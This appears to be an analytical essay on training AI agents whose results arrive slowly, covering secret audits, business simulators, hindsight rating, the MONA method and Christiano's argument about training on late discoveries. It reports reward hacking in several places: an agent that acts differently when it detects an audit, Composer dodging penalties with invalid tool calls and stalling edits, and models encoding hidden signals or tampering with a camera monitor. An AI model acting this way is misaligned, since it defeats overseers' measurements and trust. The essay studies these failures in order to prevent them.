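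Keeping the choice of audits secret matters as much as making it random. Suppose offering half-price contracts raises the proxy score by $30,000 but lowers true profit by $20,000. If the agent can't tell which plans the developer will audit, offering these contracts lowers its average reward by $20,000, and training discourages them. If it can tell, it can leave them out of the audited plans and offer them everywhere else, gaining $30,000 in reward each time. The audits would find nothing wrong, so the estimate would be precise but wrong. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well in each situation and can therefore teach the agent to act differently when it sees signs of an audit.

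The developer should therefore choose which firms to audit at random, after the agent has finished its plans. If the agent goes on making decisions during the year, it must not learn which firms were chosen from requests for extra records or visits from an accountant. The owners shouldn't know either, since an owner who expects an audit may run the firm more carefully. The developer can check for leaks by comparing the audited firms with the unaudited ones. If half-price contracts are common among the unaudited firms but almost absent among the audited ones, and chance can't explain the gap, the agent or the owners have probably found out which firms are being audited.

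## Simulating the consequences

Audits reduce the number of results a developer has to pay for, but each result still takes a year to arrive. A simulator, a program that calculates what would happen after each decision, can cut that wait to the time the agent and the computer take to work through a simulated year. For the heating firm, the program would apply the agent's prices and hires, determine which boilers break and which customers renew, update the firm's cash, and move on to the next day.

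The program can also save the firm's position on any morning and return to it. Past accounts show only what happened after the owner raised prices by 5%, and off-policy estimation needs other firms that chose differently. A simulator can restore the same January and raise prices by 15% instead:

effect of the choice = profit(s, a′, ω) − profit(s, a, ω)

Here s is the saved position, a and a′ are the two actions, and ω represents random events, such as weather and breakdowns, which the program keeps the same in both runs.

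Simulating two prices with the same random events makes small differences between them much easier to detect. Suppose random events give yearly profit a standard deviation of $20,000, and the better price adds $2,000. If every run has its own random events, the usual sample-size formula gives about 1,570 simulated years for each price. If both prices are simulated with the same events and their profits have a correlation of 0.99, about 16 pairs of simulated years are enough.

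### A wholesaler that loses customers slowly

Bansal and colleagues used both features in SMB Bench, their simulated produce wholesaler. The business sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with accounts. Each morning of the 90-day quarter, the model starts a new conversation and can learn what happened before only from the business records and its own notes. The model orders stock from suppliers. It can also protect an account, which means the program covers any shortfall by buying from a local market at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

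Some of the harm from a bad order is hard to see. Sales records understate demand when a product runs out. If a product sells 9 kg on a day when it is out of stock for 8 of the 16 opening hours, demand was probably about 18 kg, and a buyer who plans for 9 kg will run out again. Accounts that receive less than they ordered cut their later orders. If deliveries are 10% short for three weeks, the business loses two thirds of the account's volume. Emergency purchases prevent this but use up cash that the business needs for its next wholesale order.

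Each of six simulated businesses comes in three versions, which look identical to the model on the first morning. Accounts do not react to short deliveries in the normal version, but they do in the customer-loss and supplier-shock versions. In the supplier-shock version, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable for orders placed from day 21.

These paired conditions help separate a response to customers from a habit. Between days 14 and 88, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 raised the share of account orders it protected by 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters and by 26 points in normal quarters, where no customer reacted. The 13-point rise is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from customers' reactions. None of the 15 models that Bansal and colleagues compared in this way showed a reliably larger rise when customers reacted. A few, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, already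 protected nearly all these orders by day 14 and had little room to improve.

Only 3 of the 16 models beat a fixed buying rule that estimates demand from the past two weeks, accounts for empty shelves, and adds a small buffer. The models' averages come from 859 scored quarters.

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Script of expert wholesalers' practices | $10,795 |
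| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model | −$8,667 |

Other simulated businesses run for longer. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives models a start-up to manage for a year, and some of the start-up's clients act against its interests. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, which simulates 500 days at a software company.

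SMB Bench gives more detail on why models fail. When customers reacted, models seldom linked falling orders to their own short deliveries (21.4% of quarters) and even more rarely went on to protect every account within three days (3.7%). xAI's Grok 4.7 made the link in 26 quarters but never acted on it in time. In one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand on day 33 and didn't switch on protection until day 71.

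In one run, Google's Gemini 4 Argon responded well. It protected two customers' accounts on day 2. On day 10 it detected that those two customers were still ordering normally while the other four had cut their orders by about half, and it protected the other four accounts that morning. Because it had initially protected only some accounts, it could compare the two groups, as in a small controlled experiment.

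Bansal and colleagues also used replay to check whether actions that models failed to take would have helped. In 50 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote, after a week of empty shelves, that it should stock more of a product, but the models raised their orders in only 8. When the researchers replayed the episodes with the missing orders added, the quarter's result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

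### Training from restored mornings

The researchers then tried to train an open model to do better. They first rewarded it for individual decisions about restocking onions, scoring each morning's decision against the fixed buying rule. The daily score rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell. The score left out how one order affects others. Products on the same truck share a delivery fee, stock ages from day to day, and every purchase draws on the same cash. Developers who use a simulator can therefore still train on a bad proxy if they score only part of what it calculates.

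Copying successful models also failed. Bansal and colleagues trained a model on 65,235 actions from 44 profitable quarters, then had it finish 24 quarters from day 60. It broke down in 17 of them, mostly by writing commands in the wrong format, and never beat the original run. The published records left out the private reasoning behind the actions, which may explain the failure.

The method they settled on starts from a saved position. The simulator restores a morning between days 60 and 85 from an earlier run by a leading model, and Qwen3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters, plays the rest of the quarter four times. Each attempt earns 1 if it finishes with more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. Its weight in training is

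weight = (reward − group average) / group average

In one group, the original run had lost $3,632:

| What the model did from day 60 | Quarter's result | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the most wholesale stock | −$2,725 | 1 | +1 |
| Ordered the second most | −$2,883 | 1 | +1 |
| Switched protection off | −$3,725 | 0 | −1 |
| Ran out of cash | −$3,737 | 0 | −1 |

If only one attempt in four succeeds, it gets a weight of +3 and the others get −1. When the researchers used dollars as the reward instead, attempts that broke down scored −$65,000. This made every other attempt in the group look excellent, even those that did much worse than the original run.

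The training was short: it consisted of four updates of 16 attempts each and cost about $606. In half of the groups of four attempts, all four succeeded or all four failed, so the model learned nothing from them. Each attempt covered at most the last 30 days. The final result includes a charge for orders that unhappy customers are likely to cut over the following four weeks, but no attempt was long enough for the model to practise dealing with the effects of a mistake for two or three months.

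### What the sealed test can show

Bansal and colleagues kept one business out of all this work for a final test. The trained and untrained versions of Qwen3.8 each ran it for 12 quarters, under the same instructions to protect every account starting on the first day.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average result per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times the model switched protection off, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
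| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |

The trained model lost $1,489 less per quarter, with a standard error of $1,133. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from about $730 worse to about $3,710 better. If training had no effect on profit, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in five. Training more likely raised profit than lowered it, but the test does not establish a gain.

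The results for individual quarters are another reason for caution. When the quarters are paired by condition and random seed, results improved in eight pairs and declined in four, and one pair accounts for 60% of the total gain. In that pair, the untrained model misread a customer's onion order and switched off protection 31 times in two days. Without that pair, the average gain would be about $650.

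The fall in heavy losses is also uncertain. If the four heavy-loss quarters had fallen to the two models at random, the trained model would have had one or none about 30% of the time. The trained model also lost $9,588 in another quarter, just under the threshold.

The drop in protection reversals is better evidence because it directly measures what the training changed. The model more consistently followed a rule the researchers had worked out and given to it. Its recognition of hidden lost sales barely changed, from 84.7% to 85.6%, so the experiment doesn't show that it got better at discovering delayed consequences for itself.

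The trained model kept its promise to customers, but it didn't plan far enough ahead to do so cheaply. It spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, and about 90% of that spending occurred when it had passed up affordable wholesale offers.

If the true gain is $1,489, detecting it with 80% power would take about 55 quarters per model. That is nearly 14 years at one real wholesaler, but in a simulator the limit is the cost of computing. More runs of the same business would still provide little evidence about other businesses. On the business the researchers used for development, their selection rule had favoured the untrained model.

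### Learning to predict consequences

People wrote the rules of SMB Bench, but a model can also learn to predict consequences from examples. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to changes to computer code. A change to one program may pass all of that program's tests and still break other programs that depend on it. Running every program after every change would reveal the damage, but large systems have too many programs for that.

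Su and colleagues restored a software system to the same state several times, made a different change each time, and ran the affected programs to see which ones broke. They then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the results. When the model considers a new change, it can make several predictions, and the share that name a particular program serves as the probability that the program will break. It should fix the program in advance if

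probability of breaking > cost of the fix / cost of the break

In tests on artificial systems, each fix subtracted 0.05 points and each break subtracted 0.25, so a fix was worthwhile when the probability of a break was above 20%.

Training on 360 recorded changes raised the model's average score on new artificial systems from 0.721 to 0.773. On real software libraries not seen in training, its average score rose from 0.453 to 0.613. The comparison lacks a control group that received ordinary extra training, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the task. In a separate test, Su and colleagues found that when checks took few resources, checking every program could work better than relying on predictions.

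Such a predictor lets a developer reuse the results of expensive trials in many later decisions. But it learns from results that have already arrived. Software is unusually easy to learn from because a developer can reset a real system and try a different action. A real heating firm can't be reset, so a predictor for such firms would have to learn from one action in each situation.

### Showing the rater a simulated result

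A simulated result can also help a person judge an AI's advice. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how well it will work, and the AI's own words influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare two kinds of rating:

immediate rating ≈ expected benefit, given what the rater believes after the conversation

hindsight rating ≈ expected benefit, given what the simulator predicts without seeing the conversation

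In one method, a simulated user talks to the AI and makes a choice, and a second model works out the result. A rater sees this result before scoring the AI's advice. The second model does not read the conversation, so the AI cannot improve its score by making the rater too optimistic.

In one test, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. A model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while a model trained with hindsight told the shopper that none did.

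Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two trained models:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product met the need | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally pleased with both models at first, so immediate ratings could not have shown which gave better advice. The result is strong evidence that hindsight helps with simple purchases. During training, though, another language model stood in for the human rater, and the "future" was only a fact about a product that the simulator could look up in a table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages would need a more elaborate simulation.

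They also argue that errors in the simulation give the AI no reason to distort its advice, because the errors don't depend on what it tells the user. This addresses the risk of misleading persuasion, but the AI could still learn to recommend whatever the simulation overrates. If a simulation of the heating firm left out the cost of half-price contracts, a planning agent would learn to propose those contracts and describe them honestly.

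### Preferences that only a market reveals

Tom Reed doubts that better simulators would solve this problem. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), he argues that AI must learn tasks other than programming by being put to use, partly because no simulator can supply the practice that many tasks require. He draws on the idea, associated with the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, that people reveal what they want through what they buy and refuse. On this view, information about how people will respond to a new product does not exist until someone offers them the product, so no simulator, however intelligent, can contain it.

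Reed adds that a developer without access to the real task can't tell whether a model is getting better at it. On this view, the only reliable way to test an AI that runs restaurants is to open a restaurant. He compares simulated practice to his own preparations for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning, but his plans stop matching the game within minutes because the other players do things he didn't expect.

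SMB Bench illustrates the difficulty. Its customers cut their orders after short deliveries because the researchers wrote a rule that makes them do so, and the best policy depends on that rule. On the development business, Bansal and colleagues changed the untrained model's instructions so that it protected every account from the start and held less stock. Its average result improved by $10,616 in customer-loss quarters and worsened by $9,346 in normal ones. Considering only those two conditions, the change pays if the chance that customers react is above

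9,346 / (9,346 + 10,616) ≈ 47%

The threshold is rough because the averages come from only a few simulated quarters. Simulating more quarters could make it more precise, but finding out whether real customers react this way requires observing them.

### Where simulators match the world

Reed's objection has much less force where the rules are known, and Reed himself treats programming as an exception. A program's code determines what it does, and Su and colleagues could find out what a change would break by running the program. A simulated chess game likewise follows the same rules as a real one.

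Developers can also fit a simulator to real data. Bansal and colleagues based shoppers' hourly demand on a public dataset of fresh-food sales, took price variations from US government reports, and asked wholesalers to check the daily routine. This makes an ordinary day realistic, but it doesn't test the rule about unhappy customers. Private company records might have tested that rule, but the researchers didn't use any.

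Records also cover only what past decision-makers did. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) gives the example of a retailer that has always kept most of its stock of a product in New York. A model trained on its records may not predict delivery costs correctly if the retailer starts spreading the stock across several cities.

The best evidence that a simulator can prepare a policy for the real world comes from Amazon. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy to decide how much of each product to buy. Its simulator replays each product's actual history of demand, prices and delivery times, and recalculates stock and profit as if the policy had placed the orders. *ORPR* (2025) describes a similar simulator at the Chinese retailer JD.com that replays past demand and deliveries.

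Past sales don't include the demand that Amazon missed when a product was out of stock, so Madeka and colleagues estimated it from visits to the product's page. If one visit in twenty normally leads to a sale, 200 visits while the product is unavailable suggest about ten lost sales. Amazon then used the program to buy stock for 10,000 real products over 26 weeks, and it did better than the company's existing method.

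Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, added a learned model of deliveries, because suppliers often split an order into several shipments or send less than the retailer asked for. They also ran a real trial on thousands of products over several months. This tested the simulator directly, on orders unlike those in the records it had learned from. The new policy again beat traditional methods, and its effect on stock levels fell within the range the simulator had predicted.

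Amazon's method relies on the assumption, stated explicitly by Madeka and colleagues, that the buyer's orders do not affect demand, prices or delivery times. This is close enough to the truth for one product at a large retailer over a few months. But it rules out the main effect in SMB Bench, where customers who receive too little order less in future. The Amazon trials therefore show that replay can work when a decision has little effect on the world, but they do not show that larger effects can be simulated.

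The heating firm's year includes both kinds of consequence. A developer could replay twenty real winters to test how many engineers the firm needs, since the weather doesn't depend on staffing. But customers' responses to a price rise do depend on what the firm does, so someone has to measure them.

Even a rough measurement can be enough to decide whether to make a small change. Suppose 1,000 customers pay $300 a year each and cost $250 each to serve, and a trial finds that a 10% price rise drives away 5% of them. The rise would increase profit from $50,000 to $76,000, and would still increase it if three times as many customers left. But if the simulator is built so that every further $30 increase drives away another 50 customers, simulated profit is highest, at about $176,000, after a 92% rise, and nobody has tested a price that high. If 90% of customers left at that price instead of the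 simulated 46%, profit would fall to about $33,000.

The developer could try several price rises on randomly chosen customers for one renewal season and build the measured responses into the simulator. After that year's wait, the agent could practise on millions of simulated years. It would have to stay within the range of prices tested in the trial, and the measurements would go out of date as customers and rivals changed. The developer would need another trial for an offer that no customer has seen, such as a contract under which an AI agent decides when to replace the boiler.

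## Judging decisions at once and correcting the judgment later

Even without a trial, the heating firm's owner can form an opinion in January of a contract that lets an AI agent decide when to replace the boiler. An experienced manager could read the agent's plan, question its reasoning and score the plan the same afternoon. The developer could train on that score at once and correct it later if the accounts showed that the manager was wrong.

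Process-based feedback scores a decision by its reasoning and actions, before anyone knows the result, while outcome-based feedback scores it by what happened afterwards. Paul Christiano illustrated the difference in 2022 with an AI that writes code for a business. The developer judges the process by reading the code, asking the AI to explain its choices and evaluating everything on paper. Judging the outcome involves running the code, monitoring the computing resources it uses and seeing what users say in the first hour.

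Running an engineer's code takes only an hour, and Christiano expects developers to want the result. The test is extremely helpful, and it matters more as the engineer improves, because reviewers become less able to judge the code by reading it. Reviewers have the same difficulty with one-year plans, but they have no one-hour test for those.

### What an evaluator can recognise in advance

Ought, a research organisation working on AI tools for reasoning, made the main case for process-based feedback. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, it described systems that break a task into parts people can understand, with direct supervision of each reasoning step. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives two reasons to prefer these systems. They can work on tasks where collecting outcomes is "somewhere between expensive and impossible", such as predicting a vaccine's long-term effects. They also don't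 reward an AI for making results look better than they are.

People already trust some decisions on this basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had launched one before, because they understood its parts and deployment plan well. Ought gives the example of a review of the evidence on iron supplements. The system clarifies the question, searches for studies, checks each one for relevance, random assignment and bias, and combines those that pass. A person can check each step without waiting to see how the supplements affect anyone's health.

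Ought describes three designs for a business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns. A process-based adviser learns to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to examine them thoroughly beforehand. In a compromise between the two, the human still chooses the sensible options, but a predictor of long-term results picks among those that look equally good.

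The drawback is that the evaluator must recognise a good decision in advance. Suppose the heating agent proposes 100 unfamiliar ideas, of which 10 would make money. The manager approves 4 of those 10 and, by mistake, 9 of the other 90. An approved idea is about three times as likely to make money as an average one. But training encourages all 13 approved ideas, including the 9 that would lose money, and discourages 6 that would make money. Hiring more managers with the same background would not help much, because they would probably make the same mistakes.

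A model trained on people's opinions of its reasoning can also fool them, because it is rewarded for reasoning that looks good even if it is wrong. Models trained on quick ratings similarly learned to make wrong answers more convincing.

The approach has worked well in mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a reward model trained on judgments of each step was much more reliable than one trained on final answers. But a mathematician can check whether one line follows from another, and no such check exists for a decision such as raising prices by 5%. OpenAI said it did not know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

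Ought also concedes that developers can almost always improve any single measure by training the whole system on it. In image recognition and language processing, for example, systems trained end to end replaced more structured ones and did much better on standard benchmarks.

### How MONA works

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned judgment in advance into a specific training method. They were mainly concerned with safety, but the method also removes the need to wait for an outcome.

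Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a step by its own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow. MONA replaces those later rewards with an opinion:

MONA score for step i = rᵢ + aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, and aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves prospects for the rest of the task. After each step, the overseer rates it without seeing what follows. Training uses that score to adjust only that step, so later scores don't affect earlier steps.

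This matters when a scheme needs several steps. Suppose that in January the heating agent proposes that the owner measure its success at the end of the year by either profit or the number of renewals. If the owner chooses renewals, the agent can later score highly by selling half-price contracts, a tactic the owner has not thought of.

| Proposed measure | Owner's rating in January | Best later score | Total under ordinary training | January score under MONA |
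|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 7 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| Number of renewals | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to propose renewals, because the later 10 counts towards the January proposal. MONA teaches it to propose profit, even though the owner never noticed the loophole. David Lindner, one of the method's inventors, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that under MONA, future rewards no longer feed back to the current action. MONA therefore does not, by default, encourage schemes that the overseer doesn't understand.

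MONA does not stop cheating that takes only one step. If the owner has already decided to measure renewals, half-price contracts still score 10. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

### What happened in the tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. Both methods used the same scores, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later scores back to earlier steps.

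In the first setting, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. When trained with MONA instead, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. They think this instruction affected the training in subtle ways.

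In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

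The third was a small grid on which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. It could get extra reward by first interfering with the camera that monitored the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the published data that, in a version with a neural network, ordinary training led to the unwanted strategy in 91.5% of cases. MONA with perfect approval never led to it and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases.

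These results show that the method works as its design implies in settings where the researchers had deliberately included a scheme that a model could learn through ordinary training. Two of the three settings had only two steps, and none involved a delay.

In another test on the loan task, one more relevant to slow outcomes, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with a measured result. A second, fixed model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval for the summary. The first model again learned to signal nationality, this time to the second. Approval protects against such schemes only if it depends on whether a step looks good before its result is known. If the overseer waits for the real result and bases approval on it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

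### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can learn only strategies that its overseer can appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later thought it brilliant. An overseer would have rated it badly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems, but they recommend it for future ones whose plans people cannot follow.

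The loss is small if the overseer is good. On the grid, even quite inaccurate approval produced good behaviour when the researchers let the agent plan a limited number of steps ahead. A commenter on *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* expected an agent trained this way to complete computer tasks, though somewhat inefficiently, sometimes clicking on the wrong link. The commenter recommended showing the overseer the immediate effect of each action to prevent many simple mistakes.

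Heath tested using a trained model as the overseer. Two simple classifiers learned from examples to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the unwanted strategy, and Heath used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never used the unwanted strategy, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time.

That figure probably overstates the loss in performance, because Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath also ran most configurations only once. The result is also weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

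### Revising a score after the fact

A developer who judges plans in advance makes no use of December's accounts. Discussion of Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay on how training might lead to an AI takeover produced a proposal that uses them without delaying training. The developer immediately gives each decision a best-guess reward, then keeps revising it as more information comes in. A reward good enough to train on is always available, and the final rewards reflect late results.

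One way to do this is to make a second update that contains only the correction:

weight in the first update = provisional score − average score

weight in the later update = revised score − provisional score

Suppose the manager expects a plan to earn $60,000 when the average plan earns $55,000. The first update encourages the plan with a weight of +5 (in thousands of dollars). In December the developer learns that the plan earned only $50,000, so the correction has a weight of −10. The two weights add up to −5, the weight the plan would have had if the developer had known its profit from the start.

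By December, however, the model may no longer write plans like January's, so the correction may have little effect. The developer can also use the corrected scores to retrain a reward model that stands in for the manager. This helps with next year's plans, but only where they repeat the same mistakes. And if the developer updates the agent every month, the plans from the most recent year always have only provisional scores, and these include all of the newest and most original plans.

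Supporters expected companies to adopt the proposal by default because it would make models better at long-term planning and improve the evaluation of everything they do, as well as catching misconduct. A sceptic in the same discussion thought companies in a hurry would prefer faster training, which would leave models more short-sighted than the people running them.

Retroactive rewards also undo MONA's protection, because they reconnect January's decision to later results. In the example of the two measures, a December revision would give the agent credit for proposing renewals. A milder option is to leave last January's scores alone and show the accounts to the manager, who can then judge next January's plans better. This weakens the connection but doesn't remove it, because a scheme that distorts the accounts would also mislead the manager.

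Revising scores later could affect what a model aims for. If a model knows that careful reviewers may lower its score months later, it has less reason to deceive the person it is dealing with now, but it may also come to care about events months away. Redwood Research discusses this possibility for models that seek reward for its own sake. If such a model responds to rewards given long afterwards, developers could encourage good behaviour by promising later rewards. An adversary, such as a hostile state or an AI that the model expects to take power, could also influence the model with such promises. This worry does not apply to a model that has learned to do its work well and takes no interest in the score.

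### Christiano's objection to training on late discoveries

Christiano thinks that correcting misconduct after the fact could be worse than leaving it uncorrected. His argument has six steps:

1. Developers will use outcome-based feedback because it makes AI systems more useful, as running the code does.
2. Measured results can improve because the work is better, or because the AI has interfered with the measurements or with the people who report them. Training rewards both.
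3. People will discover some of the interference much later, for instance when they talk to users directly or notice that customers have not come back.
4. Developers will label those cases as examples of what not to do and train on them.
5. This will quickly remove the kinds of interference that people found. But the model could have learned either of two rules: never interfere, or never interfere in a way that people will discover later.
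6. A model that follows the second rule cares about what people will find in the future. It has acquired a long-term aim, although its developers wanted only a short task done. If they keep training away every problem that they can find and correct, the problems that remain will be those they can't correct.

The first four steps are plausible, and each describes what a sensible business might do, but the argument depends most on the fifth. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to inflate a figure, and later checks would uncover 80 of them. It gains 1 point for each inflated figure that goes undetected and loses 5 for each one that is uncovered. An agent that always inflates the figure scores −380, one that never does scores 0, and one that does so only in the 20 undetectable cases scores +20. So the rewards slightly favour inflating the figure only when nobody will find out, provided that the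 agent can tell the cases apart. If the checks are random and secret, like the audits described earlier, it can't tell, so each attempt loses 3.8 points on average and honesty scores best.

Christiano compares the problem to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data instead of the general pattern. He adds that the problem could arise even if nobody trained on the late discoveries. For example, if 5% of AI systems have long-term aims and the other 95% take every short-term opportunity to interfere, developers who discard the systems they catch will be left with the 5%.

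He made a "wild guess" that short-term interference had a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022. He gave no probability for the later steps.

### Would employers notice?

The main reply to Christiano was that the problem could grow only if businesses ignored a danger to themselves. A power station's emissions mostly harm other people, but a dishonest AI would harm the firm using it, much as a dishonest employee or sloppy accounts would. Firms already take expensive precautions against both of those. To keep firms from noticing the problem, AI systems would have to hide the evidence almost perfectly, which is hard even for a very capable system.

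Christiano agreed that interference would almost certainly affect profits and cause some annoyance, and he doubted that AI systems would be very good at hiding it, at least until training made them so. But he thought a firm could deal with the annoyance without solving the underlying problem. If a kind of misconduct is common enough to cost money, a little extra training will usually make it disappear, and the firm gets the behaviour it paid for whichever rule its model learned. Christiano expected developers to adopt a real solution if it were fairly easy. Otherwise, he expected competition to favour developers willing to train away the symptoms.

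The reply is therefore strong for misconduct that appears in a firm's own accounts, but much weaker for misconduct that stays hidden after the obvious cases are gone or that mostly harms others. Employers' vigilance may even lead to the late discoveries that Christiano worries about.

Christiano thought that experiments could probably show which rule a model had learned. A developer could train only on misconduct that comes to light within a month and keep a more thorough one-year review out of training. Here are some invented results:

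| | Plans with misconduct that a one-month check finds | Plans with misconduct that only the one-year review finds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| After training, if the model learned not to interfere | 1% | 1% |
| After training, if it learned to avoid discovery | 1% | 9% |

By the usual formula, about 110 plans in each group would be enough to tell 1% from 9%. But the 9% would also have an innocent explanation, since the model might have learned narrowly that certain acts are wrong, without considering discovery at all. To test this, the developer could tell the model that a review will follow after a month in some cases and after a year in others. If the model's misconduct changes with the announced date, it is taking discovery into account, and if not, it has probably just learned too narrow a lesson.

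A model that recognises the experiment could behave well throughout it, so a good result would be less informative than a bad one. The developer must also keep the one-year review out of training so that it remains an independent test.

### Training on live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published two accounts of updating models from customers' behaviour. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

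0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Jain described the approach as unusual because most other companies released new models only every few months.

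In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks (*Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor converts billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions, and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparative trial with users, the updated model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

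Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. The model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

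These cases match the early steps of Christiano's argument on a small scale, but they do not show a model acquiring a longer-term aim. Cursor also fixed the faults in the reward that had encouraged the behaviour. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users complain when their work isn't done. This protects well against failures that users notice within the hour, but offers little protection when the harm comes later, such as code that becomes hard to change, or when users like what harms them, such as the flattery that users' ratings seem to have encouraged in GPT-4o.

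Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to slow down as agents take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Each response would be more informative, because the user would be judging finished work. But both Cursor accounts stress that the data should come from the version in training, or one very close to it. With a release every five hours, a result that took a year to arrive would be about a model roughly 1,750 versions behind the current one.

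## Whether training on quick feedback carries over to slow outcomes

A result that arrives 1,750 versions late can still show whether an agent does its job, though it is of little use for training. The heating firms' developer could train the planning agent only on tasks that take minutes or days to score, and use the annual accounts to check it. This works if what the model learns on quick tasks carries over to plans whose results take a year to appear. In 2021, the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano debated whether it would.

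### Training feedback and deployment feedback

Ngo divided measurements into training feedback and deployment feedback. Training feedback, such as a user's rating, is practical to collect for the many attempts that update a model. Deployment feedback, such as a year-long study of firms that used the agent, is practical only for judging a finished or deployed model.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that deployment feedback might cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per evaluation as training feedback, because a developer needs it only once per model, not for every training example. If a training score cost $1, evaluating a finished model would cost $1,000 to $10,000. Ngo expected the gap to be several orders of magnitude, with thousands of researchers spending years studying the effects of the most powerful systems. Deployment feedback can also cover much longer periods, an advantage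 that is hard to express as a cost.

Deployment feedback also has much less influence on what a model becomes. Suppose the developer trains 16 versions of the agent, tries each for a year and keeps the best. The choice conveys at most

log₂ 16 = 4 bits

By comparison, a million pass-or-fail training attempts can provide up to a million bits. If the versions' true profits vary with a standard deviation of $5,000 and the evaluation is exact, the best of 16 will earn about $8,800 more than the average. That gain is worth having, but choosing the best version will not produce an ability that none of the 16 had.

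The same weakness makes deployment feedback harder to game. If one finished model in a thousand happens to fool a one-year review, the chance that at least one of the 16 will do so is only about 1.6%. Training on the review's results would instead reinforce deception each time it succeeded. Ngo concluded that a year of trial and error is a very weak force, and that people improve things mostly through deliberate design and quick experiments.

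The four-bit limit applies only to picking a winner. A developer learns far more from a review that explains why the agent lost customers, and can then redesign the training. Christiano expected people to search for training methods whose models do well on deployment feedback. That search can be powerful only if the developer understands why a model failed.

### Ngo's case for general reasoning

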